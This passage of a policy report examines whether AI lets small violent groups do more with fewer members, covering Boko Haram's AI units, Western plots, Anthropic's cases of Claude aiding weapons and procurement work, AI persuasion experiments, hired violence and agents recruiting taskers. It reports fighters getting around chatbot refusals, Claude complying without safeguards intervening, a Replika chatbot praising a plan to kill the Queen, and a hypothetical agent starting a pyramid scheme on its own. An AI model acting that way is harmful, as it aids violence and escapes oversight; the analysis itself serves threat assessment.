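Commercial interests can lead companies to overstate or understate the harm they report. A dramatic case makes a company's model look powerful and its investigators look skilled. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces a shift to autonomous attacks and promotes Google's own AI defence product on the same page. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the abilities attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. But companies also have reasons to play down harm done with their products, and these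 reports do contain unflattering admissions. In one surveillance case, Anthropic found that Claude had complied across many sessions without its safeguards intervening.

Outside evidence confirms some of the operations but not how much of the work AI did. Microsoft's investigators described one of the Russian espionage operator's methods in July 2026. Researchers who track Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led to the radio station and independently confirmed who was involved. American security agencies issued an advisory the same week as Anthropic's September report, but it was about Chinese companies copying American AI models. To test the claims about staffing, investigators would still need to compare the companies' logs with records of how many people took part and how long they worked.

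The most cautious findings from Google and OpenAI are also becoming dated. By September 2026 Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In November Google headlined a new edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) with the judgement that activity by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases had not used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. An attacker who got past those models' safeguards might need even fewer people.

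## Armed groups and attackers known to have used AI

A violent attack requires weapons, transport and somebody at the scene, so AI should save the organisers a smaller share of their work than it saves a hacker. Researchers long had little evidence to test this, because most of the AI use they could see was propaganda that armed groups posted online. They can now learn about some of the groups' other uses of AI from police investigations, AI companies' records and interviews with former fighters.

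### Boko Haram's AI units

The fullest account is a study by Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, which published it in July 2026. She studied Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State-aligned Islamic State West Africa Province. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. She said she could reach them only because she had worked on the case for almost a decade, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

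The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Members of these units questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other people. They also managed the accounts and paid for subscriptions. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed questions up to a commander or the unit and waited for an answer. Juelich said in an interview quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that the factions had "really institutionalised" AI, and that its use went well beyond a few curious commanders.

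Much of the expertise came from abroad. Former members of the Islamic State faction described repeated visits by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the visitors also supplied laptops. JAS members said they had been trained through different jihadist contacts.

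That training session had about as many people as the largest group that counts as small, so Boko Haram is a poor model for a cell of five. Both factions already had specialised branches before they had AI units. ISS Africa's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes a police service in each, with agents who collect information while living among civilians as farmers, traders or artisans. An organisation like that can spare several people to work with chatbots, which a cell of five could not do. The cell would hardly need a separate unit, though, because each member could use a chatbot directly.

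Boko Haram's experience supports Byman and Subrahmanian's view that AI does not replace organisational infrastructure. The factions used their existing infrastructure, including foreign allies, money and a chain of command, to get AI working. Limiting access may also have let leaders control what fighters asked and what records they left, the problem at the centre of Shapiro's dilemma. But a fighter with an urgent question had to wait for someone else to ask it.

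### Organising help and technical help

HSToday's account of the study describes AI use for weapons, tactics, operational security and reviews of past missions. The news summary *Boko Haram's AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* adds vehicle modification, translation and logistics. The table sorts these uses into organising and technical help.

| Reported use | Kind of help |
|---|---|
| Deciding how many fighters to send and how to coordinate them | Mostly organising |
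| Reviewing what went wrong after an attack | Mostly organising |
| Operational security | Mostly organising |
| Supporting logistics | Organising |
| Adjusting tactics during an attack | Both |
| Translating technical information | Both |
| Identifying captured equipment and fixing weapons | Technical |
| Making explosives more powerful | Technical |
| Modifying vehicles | Technical |

Some of these choices are debatable. Deciding how to deploy fighters is planning, but good advice about it also draws on military expertise.

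The most specific evidence is about technical help. One former member said the group's explosions had been smaller before it consulted AI. The evidence about logistics is much weaker, because the summaries mention it only in general terms. AI might have compared prices, planned supply routes or answered an occasional question about fuel.

We would expect this imbalance from a force with many fighters and few engineers. An engineer working alone might use the same chatbot mostly for non-technical help, so the factions' preference for technical help is weak evidence of what a small group would want.

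A former fighter recalled that his group once sent 200 people on a raid and lost 60 of them. With help from AI, he said, the group learned that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* also describes this change to smaller, better-coordinated units.

The former fighter's account does not establish that each of the 20 fighters was as effective as ten, because it does not say that 20 people achieved what 200 had attempted, or that the targets were similar. An experienced officer could have given the same advice, and the group might have learned the same lesson from losing 60 people. The 20 also had the rest of the faction to supply them, scout for them and shelter them afterwards.

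Even so, smaller raids could affect total harm. A faction with 200 fighters could in principle carry out ten raids of 20 instead of one raid of 200, if it had enough competent leaders and vehicles. By letting a group divide its fighters into more units, AI could then make attacks more frequent, as Clauset and Gleditsch describe for larger organisations, but without any growth in membership.

The group still had to learn by experience, even with advice from AI. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the group lost many fighters while training in a tactic it had developed with AI. A cell of five might not survive its first such mistake, whereas a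 large insurgency can absorb the losses and try again.

### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich's study has an advantage over company reports because former members can describe who was allowed to ask the chatbot, what happened after it answered, and how commanders used the advice, which a chat record would not show. Former members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, which makes it less likely that one group of friends invented the story.

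The accounts are retrospective, and the 57 interviews were with only 27 people. Former members may exaggerate how advanced their group was, or forget which ideas came from a chatbot and which from a colleague. People who agree to talk to a researcher may also differ from those who remain in the group.

News reports give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich writes that she conducted interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, and her own account is the better authority. The earlier dates may refer to the events the interviewees described. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and specialists who were last involved in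 2024.

Most of what these people remember happened when chatbots answered questions and a person did the rest, so their accounts cannot show what an insurgency could do with the teams of AI agents available in late 2026.

It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the people who taught the group to use it. Juelich suggests that knowledge of AI spread between jihadist groups through the channels they had long used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. If the same contacts taught several of these subjects, a former member might credit AI with an improvement that came partly from a human instructor.

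Juelich argues that researchers had underestimated how widely and systematically terrorist groups use AI. She does not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Her interviews support her argument about use better than they would support any claim about how much AI helped, because a former member can reliably remember that an AI unit existed without knowing how the group would have performed without it.

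Chatbots refused some of the factions' requests, but trained members said they could get around the refusals, and foreign trainers helped when they could not. Someone acting alone would have no such trainers, although the GAO investigators got past safeguards in their tests without that kind of help. Juelich did not test whether the factions' methods would still work on newer models.

### Attackers in Europe and North America

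Lone attackers and small cells in richer countries are closer to the small groups this report is about. Since early 2025, police there have found a growing number of plots in which someone consulted a chatbot. Small Wars Journal (2025) noted this rise, especially among people acting alone or inspired by a group they had never joined.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, looked for terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which generative AI had an operational role. Its article, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), leaves out people who used AI only for propaganda. It gives the number of plots as "at least eleven" in one place and twelve in another, and analyses twelve. It opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack.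 Police allege that he used AI in the planning, but have released few details.

Selecting plots because they involved AI is a sensible way to learn how plotters use it, but it cannot show whether AI made the plots more likely to succeed, because the collection has no similar plots without AI. Twelve cases would also be too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If six had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent. The selection also depends on investigators discovering that a plotter used AI, which is easier when they have arrested someone and seized a phone.

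GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes three cases from 2025 in more detail:

- In Las Vegas in January, a person who died by suicide in an explosion had used generative AI in planning the incident.
- In Pirkkala, Finland, in May, a 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school had used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack.
- In New York in June, police arrested a person for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks, and the suspect claimed to have used AI to help make it.

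Each account describes one attacker, but many plots involved only one person before capable AI existed. START found that about two-thirds of jihadist plots in the United States did. If AI made no difference and the same proportion held elsewhere, about eight of any twelve plots would involve one person, and chance alone would produce ten or more about 18 percent of the time. A list of mostly lone attackers would therefore be weak evidence that groups are shrinking because AI has replaced accomplices.

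The cases also differ in how much organising AI could have saved. A school stabbing needs no supply chain or division of labour, so AI help with the manifesto may have saved the attacker some writing without making the attack easier. The New York suspect described technical help, but the only evidence for it is the suspect's word. Planning is closer to organising, but GNET writes that it is difficult to determine AI's specific impact in any of the three cases.

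In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass describes lone attackers turning to AI for help that human "virtual planners" used to give. If he is right, AI is replacing a distant adviser rather than a member of the cell, which would change the attacker's effective size very little. Attackers often failed even with such an adviser, as did 89 percent of the remotely directed Islamic State plots in Dass's earlier count. AI could still lead to more plots, because a chatbot can advise many more people at once than an experienced planner can.

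*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes a case involving a cell instead of one person. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research explosives before a deadly attack near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The reported help was technical, and none of these accounts describes an AI agent dividing work among plotters or handling their purchases, the kind of help that would most increase a cell's effective size.

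European security services have not reported a general change in the threat. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and concluded that the threat was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of these reports came out in 2025, so they largely predate the most capable agents. A national threat level is also a crude measure, because it combines many groups and could stay the same even if a few cells became much more capable.

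### Weapons developers and a buyer

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work. The actors were in China, Russia and Yemen, and only some could count as small groups. These cases show AI taking over jobs inside a team more clearly than the terrorism cases do.

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop software for guided weapons. Its members ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating work to a small team, and says Claude took the place of human software engineers.

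This is coordination, but AI filling three roles does not necessarily do the work of three engineers. A reviewer with only an hour of work a week contributes much less than a full-time colleague, and Anthropic gives no figures for the hours saved or the size of the cell. The reviewer and the coder were both instances of Claude, so they may also have shared the same weaknesses.

The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. AI may have helped them find an explanation sooner, but they would still have needed another rocket and somewhere to launch it. AI had sped up only the software work, so the rest of the work limited how much faster the whole project could go (Amdahl's law). Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had deployed a working weapon.

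Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that could run without Claude. A ban can stop a group from using an AI model, but the group keeps whatever it has already made with it.

The cell may not have been a small group in the sense used here. One of its three programmes aimed to develop a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, which would presumably require the money and facilities of a state or a large armed force. If so, Claude strengthened one team within a much bigger organisation.

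The second case involves a group closer in size to the small groups this report covers. Anthropic describes a small team of Russian freelancers who did civilian and military work and were not part of the state. In May 2026 they set out to build software for a swarm of attack drones, and Claude wrote and tested code directly in their project files. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, but eight had done only ordinary freelance work. The weapons work was therefore a sideline for the group, or perhaps for only some of its members.

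The freelancers tested their software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that they flew a swarm. Anthropic believes they had ties to a regional university. They also claimed to have received money from Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this claim.

Claude's help to both teams was mostly technical, but it also reduced the number of programmers they needed, so each could do the work of a larger team. Technical skill and labour are hard to separate when the task is writing software, because the same tool supplies both.

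Anthropic adds that the people developing weapons software already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. These cases are therefore a poor fit for Amodei's argument about untrained people. They suggest a different concern, that a few capable engineers could take on a project that once needed many more.

In the third case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to source goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The user was handling five streams of work, including a contract to build a hospital. Claude looked for suppliers in several countries, drafted correspondence in three languages and wrote briefings for the user's director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

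Claude also ran the back office with agents that operated a web browser. They collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender, combined several spreadsheets and updated the manager's planning tools. Anthropic says this fully automated work that would otherwise have taken a procurement clerk a lot of manual effort.

It is the clearest case here of AI doing logistics, and a rough estimate shows how much labor it might save. Suppose a clerk needed fifteen minutes to find and record each price. A tender with forty items would take ten hours, so four tenders a week would keep one clerk busy full time. If AI did that work, a manager working full time on everything else would have an effective size of about two people. The fifteen minutes and the four tenders are invented, and the estimate leaves out any time the manager spent correcting mistakes.

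The agents automated only the paperwork. The manager already had an employer, paying customers and willing suppliers. Anthropic's account does not establish that all the goods reached their buyers. A covert cell could use the same software to compare prices, but it would lack the business relationships the manager relied on to get goods delivered.

Such help is hard for an AI company to detect. Anthropic notes that each of the manager's requests looked mundane on its own, since ordinary firms ask for price quotes and look up suppliers every day. Compliance tests would probably miss such help too.

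Another user, in China, claimed to lead a three-person team that produced defence intelligence. The user had Claude gather public information about foreign weapons and their suppliers, edit reports and draft briefings for senior leaders. One report ran to 23 pages. Claude could probably help three people produce far more such documents, but Anthropic does not say how many the team wrote before it had AI, or whether anyone acted on the results.

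### Efficiency or new capability

Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke note that analysts have warned about armed groups misusing AI since at least 2018. Sceptics in terrorism studies reply that many of these warnings describe what a group could do rather than what any group has done. They accept that AI speeds up research, translation and the production of propaganda, but argue that it adds little operational capability because terrorists could already study a target with a search engine and online maps.

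The sceptics also argue that terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that a chatbot that produces false information is not reliable. Officials once feared that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction or launch devastating cyberattacks, but many attackers used knives and vehicles. Spending money and attention on unlikely attacks leaves less for preventing common ones.

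In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian similarly expect AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They quote the complaint that claims about the subject "are often shaped by speculative worst-case scenarios". Computer Weekly reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, was uncertain in 2025 how far terrorist groups would adopt AI.

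Juelich's study largely establishes that Boko Haram has adopted AI. Two factions gave AI staff, money and a place in the chain of command, which they would probably not have done for a passing experiment. Her findings also weaken the argument that terrorists will avoid AI because they prefer simple tools. Chatbots are cheap and accept ordinary language, so they are close to the tools terrorists have usually liked, although the factions needed training to get what they wanted from them.

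The later evidence does not settle whether AI made these groups more capable. Former members reported more powerful explosives, which would be a real gain if AI caused it, but a technical rather than an organisational one. The best evidence that AI helped with organising is one man's recollection about smaller raids and a manager's automated paperwork. ICCT's cases show that plotters in Europe and North America also use chatbots, but not whether the chatbots helped them.

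The sceptics' distinction between efficiency and capability also matters less for a group that is short of people, because saving labour can make a new operation possible. Suppose five people have ten days for a job, which gives them 50 person-days of labour, and an AI tool cuts the work by 40 percent. If the job takes 40 person-days without AI, they can already do it, and the tool only saves them time. If it takes 80, they can do it only with the tool, which reduces the work to 48 person-days.

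The sceptics' finding is therefore more reassuring if few groups are held back by a moderate shortage of labour. The American records suggest that such groups are a minority, because police stopped about half of all plots before the plotters could attempt anything. A lone attacker with a knife needs no extra labour, and the Yemeni cell still needed hardware for its next test. Groups whose plans involve a lot of correspondence, purchasing or software have more to gain from AI.

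Boko Haram's record might allow a better test if some commanders received AI training earlier than others. Researchers could compare changes in their raids with changes in untrained commanders' raids over the same months, which would control for events that affected everyone, such as an army offensive. But the factions chose whom to train, and may have chosen commanders who were already improving. Researchers would also need to know what else the foreign visitors taught them.

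## Recruitment by persuasion and by hire

A group that needs more people can persuade them to become committed members or pay strangers for single tasks. A member shares the group's aim, can do one job after another and usually knows enough to expose the group. A hired stranger works for money and need not know what the job is for. Both kinds of recruitment involve writing to many people, which AI does well. The evidence about persuasion comes mostly from experiments on ordinary political opinions, and the evidence about hiring comes from crimes organised through messaging apps.

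### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which tried to move them towards a set position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the last experiment, the average shift ranged from 8.6 points for an older version of GPT-4o to 11.8 for a newer one. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift. Reading a 200-word message by an AI model moved people about a third less than a conversation did, so a chatbot might persuade better than the propaganda that armed groups already post.

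A small group would not need a company's best model to persuade people. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the fear that AI will win recruits by tailoring its arguments to each person.

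Newer AI models have also out-persuaded skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite competitive debaters. The models wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly. When limited to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had practised against AI. An AI posing as a human recruiter would have to accept the same limits or risk giving itself away, but it would still argue as well as a trained debater and could hold many conversations at once.

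AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A recruiter could presumably slow the decline by staying in touch, but these experiments did not test this.

All these participants were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant moment. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

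| | Shift in opinion | Shift in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Forty percent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. The main obstacle was getting people to discuss the subject, just as the main obstacle for the fake news sites was finding readers. An extremist group may find this easier, because some sympathisers seek such groups out and a recruiter can argue openly with them.

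### From an opinion to a commitment

Changing people's minds and getting them to act are different tasks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked people in Britain to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (r = 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero). Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

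This suggests that AI would be more useful for getting sympathisers to act than for converting opponents, and a violent group presumably recruits among its sympathisers. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk. When the same researchers asked people to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, the AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. Joining a violent group can lead to prison or death, so if the effect already shrinks when a request is slightly tedious, the petition result is a poor guide to recruitment for violence.

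Small average shifts in willingness to join a violent group could still matter at the extremes. Suppose that this willingness follows a bell curve and that one person in 10,000 is willing enough to join. If a conversation moved everyone by 0.36 standard deviations, nearly four people in 10,000 would be willing enough. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would raise the number only to about 1.1. The calculation assumes that AI changes people's willingness to join as easily as their opinion of a policy, and that it moves the most extreme people as much as everyone else. The petition experiments cast doubt on the first assumption. On the second, Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with stronger views, although this depended on how they analysed the data.

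Sceptics in terrorism studies argue that joining a violent movement is a social process that varies from person to person, and that nobody has shown how to automate it. People resist messages that conflict with their beliefs, and they judge messages partly by what their friends think. A movement that reveres religious authority may also lose credibility if its spiritual guidance comes from software. Jensen and colleagues found a link between cliques and violence, which fits this argument.

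A social process can happen online. Fortune's *A third of EU terror suspects arrested last year were under 18* (2026) reports warnings from authorities that violent online networks involving young people increasingly lead to attacks offline. But those networks consist of people, and whether a chatbot could replace them is an open question.

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail is the best-known evidence that AI can sometimes help persuade a person to attempt violence. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, and a court later convicted him of treason. He had talked at length with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), by the legal scholar Joshua Krook, describes the exchanges but wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace. On 5 December, Chail first told Sarai that he was an assassin,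 and it replied that it was impressed. It called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he acted.

The chatbot Sarai gave Chail some of the support a comrade would have given him, which counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' argument. So does the romance-scam trial's finding that an AI agent could win a stranger's trust within a week. But Chail thought of the attack himself, he was mentally ill, and the chatbot seems to have agreed with him rather than set out to recruit him. One case also cannot show how often this happens among the many users of companion chatbots.

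His case also shows that encouragement does little to enlarge a group. Chail still acted alone. A group would need him to accept direction, and its leaders would have to decide whether he was sincere, unstable or working for the police. An AI recruiter could question a candidate for weeks, but an undercover officer could give convincing answers, perhaps with the help of another AI system.

### Violence and sabotage for hire

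Hiring people avoids much of the difficulty of persuading them, because they can do the work for money without believing in the cause. European police have seen a market for hired violence grow online. In April 2025 Europol set up a taskforce called Grimm to deal with "violence as a service", in which clients pay for anything from an assault to a murder and recruiters use social media and messaging apps to find someone to do it.

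*Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that the taskforce, which covers 11 countries, identified more than 1,400 people in its first year. Investigators also found over 14,000 accounts linked to the trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles 'violence-as-a-service'* (2026). These figures cannot show how likely a hired attacker is to be caught, because nobody knows how many people took such jobs without police noticing.

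Many recruits are very young. ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) reports that some are only 13. Sweden cannot prosecute children under 15, which Blackburn says makes them valuable to gangs there. The Norwegian police statement *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025) says that the networks deliberately use young people to reduce their own risk, and that these recruits are drawn in by money, status or a feeling of belonging. Even paid recruits may therefore have motives other than money.

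Police have also arrested organisers. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* reports 193 arrests in Grimm's first six months, 84 of them as recruiters, 63 as attackers, 40 as enablers and 6 as instigators. In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five more suspected organisers and recruiters, some of whom they believe directed crimes from abroad, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026).

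Police arrested more recruiters than attackers, which may partly reflect whom they chose to pursue. It may also mean that finding people takes a lot of labour. If so, an AI system that could do the recruiters' work would save these networks many staff, but it would not provide everything else the jobs required. Police accuse one Dutch suspect of driving the getaway car for two minors, and Europol says that networks trained recruits and supplied them with weapons.

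Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe gives a better idea of how well hired strangers perform. Russia has far more money than a small group, but it was similarly short of people there because European countries had expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, former Wagner recruiters now look for people in financial difficulty who will carry out sabotage.

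ICCT and the think tank GLOBSEC counted 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identified 172 perpetrators (Notes from Poland, 2026). About 95 percent of the perpetrators were civilians without formal ties to an intelligence service. Unlike the gangs, Russia relied mainly on adults. *Russia’s low-level agents*, a study of 145 such people, found that they were mostly men in their mid-thirties.

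Sources disagree about how often the sabotage succeeded. An earlier edition of the ICCT and GLOBSEC count, reported by DW, listed 89 acts that went ahead and 21 that the authorities foiled, a success rate of 81 percent. According to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*, European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, which would put the rate below 50 percent. Both could be accurate, because the services keep many foiled plots secret and ICCT counts only incidents it can confidently attribute to Russia. The standard of proof greatly affects the count. German agencies alone recorded 320 suspected attempts in 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

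Officials told the *Financial Times* that hiring through intermediaries let Russia expand its sabotage campaign cheaply but made the campaign less competent and less secret. Poland's Internal Security Agency reported in May 2026 that Russia was turning from one-time recruits to "professional" operations that draw on organised crime. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reports that Poland had arrested 62 people in two years of espionage investigations. If the agency is right, Russia, which has perhaps the most experience of hiring strangers, has found them inadequate for some of its aims.

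Russia can also tolerate failure better than a small group could. Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), argues that even failed attacks serve Moscow by spreading fear and taking up security services' time. Suppose each hired person has a 50 percent chance of doing the job. A sponsor that orders a hundred separate acts of vandalism gets about fifty. A crew whose single plan depends on all four of its hired people has about a 6 percent chance of success, or about 32 percent if it can hire one replacement for each person who fails.

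### Agents that hire people

People did all the recruiting in these cases. Krook argues that AI agents could soon do it by posting jobs on freelancing websites. An agent with a payment card could then get physical work done without a robot. It could also split a criminal plan into errands that each look harmless, so that the people doing them, whom he calls taskers, would not know what they were part of.

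On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can already advertise jobs for people, such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting or tasting food. In February 2026, one agent asked for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. The advertisement shows that an agent can offer work, but not that anyone turned up. Some users call the site a scam. The shop that Andon Labs set up in San Francisco is stronger evidence that agents can manage people, since its agent supervised staff and dismissed one of them, though those workers had a lawful employer and knew what the job was.

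The criminal crews in Krook's paper are hypothetical. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to make money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme on its own initiative. In another, a user deliberately has an agent organise a robbery. Krook cites real events as support, including the Chail case and the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude, but an AI agent did not hire people for a crime in either of those two.

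Krook's main concern is who would be guilty. Under English law, a person who carries out part of a crime without knowing it may be an *innocent agent*, and the guilt passes to whoever used them. His example is an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. A tasker who knows nothing would have the same protection as the wife, but one who suspects a crime and avoids asking might not.

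The chain of criminal liability breaks if the organiser is an AI system, because the system has no legal personality and cannot form criminal intent. In the pyramid scheme, the user never intended a crime and the developer did not foresee one, so Krook concludes that nobody may be liable. He proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users and taskers who take commonly known risks. He also proposes offences for deliberately bypassing safeguards, and would make developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability might make taskers more careful, but it could also punish a courier who believed a convincing lie, and a courier is usually easier to find than the person behind the agent.

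This gap in the law matters less for a group that intends harm. A user who tells an agent to organise a robbery is guilty whether people or software make the arrangements, and Krook notes that the chat logs could be evidence. Guilt becomes uncertain mainly if the agent commits a different crime that the user could not have foreseen. In a deliberate plot, the difficulty would be finding the organiser, because a tasker who knows only an account name can tell the police very little.

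### Labour, loyalty and secrecy

A committed recruit adds more labour than a hired stranger. On a ten-day plan, one new member who works throughout adds ten person-days, while six strangers hired for a day each add six in total. But the strangers can be in six places at once and do physical jobs that an AI agent cannot. The European cases show that they are also easier to find. No experiment has come close to showing that AI can produce committed members for a violent group.

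AI seems more likely to raise a small group's effective size through hiring than through persuasion. Most of the gain would come from AI doing the recruiters' work, especially writing to candidates, answering their questions and replacing those who drop out. This would help most with plans made up of simple, separate jobs, and least with plans that require people to rely on each other or keep going when something goes wrong. A hired person may also take the money and disappear, and an AI agent would find it hard to check a job it cannot see.

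The effect on secrecy depends on what the strangers know. In the simple model of leaks, if four trusted members each have a 5 percent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. If four strangers were each four times as likely to talk and all could identify the leader, the chance that the leader is exposed would be 59 percent. If only one in four of those who talked could lead police to the leader, that chance would fall to 19 percent. Hiring people who know nothing can make up for their lack of loyalty if the payments, accounts and supplies do not lead back to the leader either.

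People who turn the job down can also report the approach. Suppose a group has to approach 40 people to hire four, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 33 percent. An AI agent could approach 400 people just as easily, which would raise that chance to 98 percent. Not every report would lead police to the group, but in the American records, plotters who tried to recruit, all without automation, had much lower odds of success than those who did not.

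## Whether relying on AI hides a group or exposes it

A group that replaces members with AI has fewer people who might talk to the police. But if the AI runs on a company's servers, the company can read what the group writes, close its accounts and report it. Whether the smaller group is harder to discover depends on how often the company notices a plot and how it responds.

### Adding the company to the formula

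In the simple model of leaks, each of *n* members has a chance *p* of talking, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Let *q* be the chance that the AI company detects the plot and tells the police in time. If the company's actions are independent of the members', the chance of exposure becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *q*).

Suppose AI lets a group manage with *m* members instead of *n*. The group's risk of exposure falls only if *q* is smaller than 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*), the chance that at least one of the people it no longer needs would have talked. The table uses invented numbers, with a 5 percent chance that each member talks.

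| Members before and after using AI | Exposure without AI | With AI, if *q* is 10 percent | With AI, if *q* is 50 percent | Value of *q* at which AI makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 4 | 64 percent | 27 percent | 59 percent | 56 percent |
| 20, then 10 | 64 percent | 46 percent | 70 percent | 40 percent |
| 6, then 4 | 26 percent | 27 percent | 59 percent | 10 percent |
| 1, then 1 | 5 percent | 15 percent | 53 percent | 0 percent |

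In this model, a large group that replaces most of its members with AI is less likely to be exposed, even if the AI company is fairly watchful. A lone attacker has no members to replace, so using a monitored AI service can only raise the risk of exposure. This matters because most jihadist plots in the United States already involve only one person. The result also depends on how discreet the members are. If each had only a one in a thousand chance of talking, replacing sixteen of them would lower the group's risk of exposure only if *q* were below 1.6 percent.

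The formula leaves out relatives, neighbours and other outsiders, who gave far more of the first warnings in American cases than fellow plotters did. If they are equally likely to notice the group with or without AI, including them would raise every exposure figure in the table but leave the last column unchanged.

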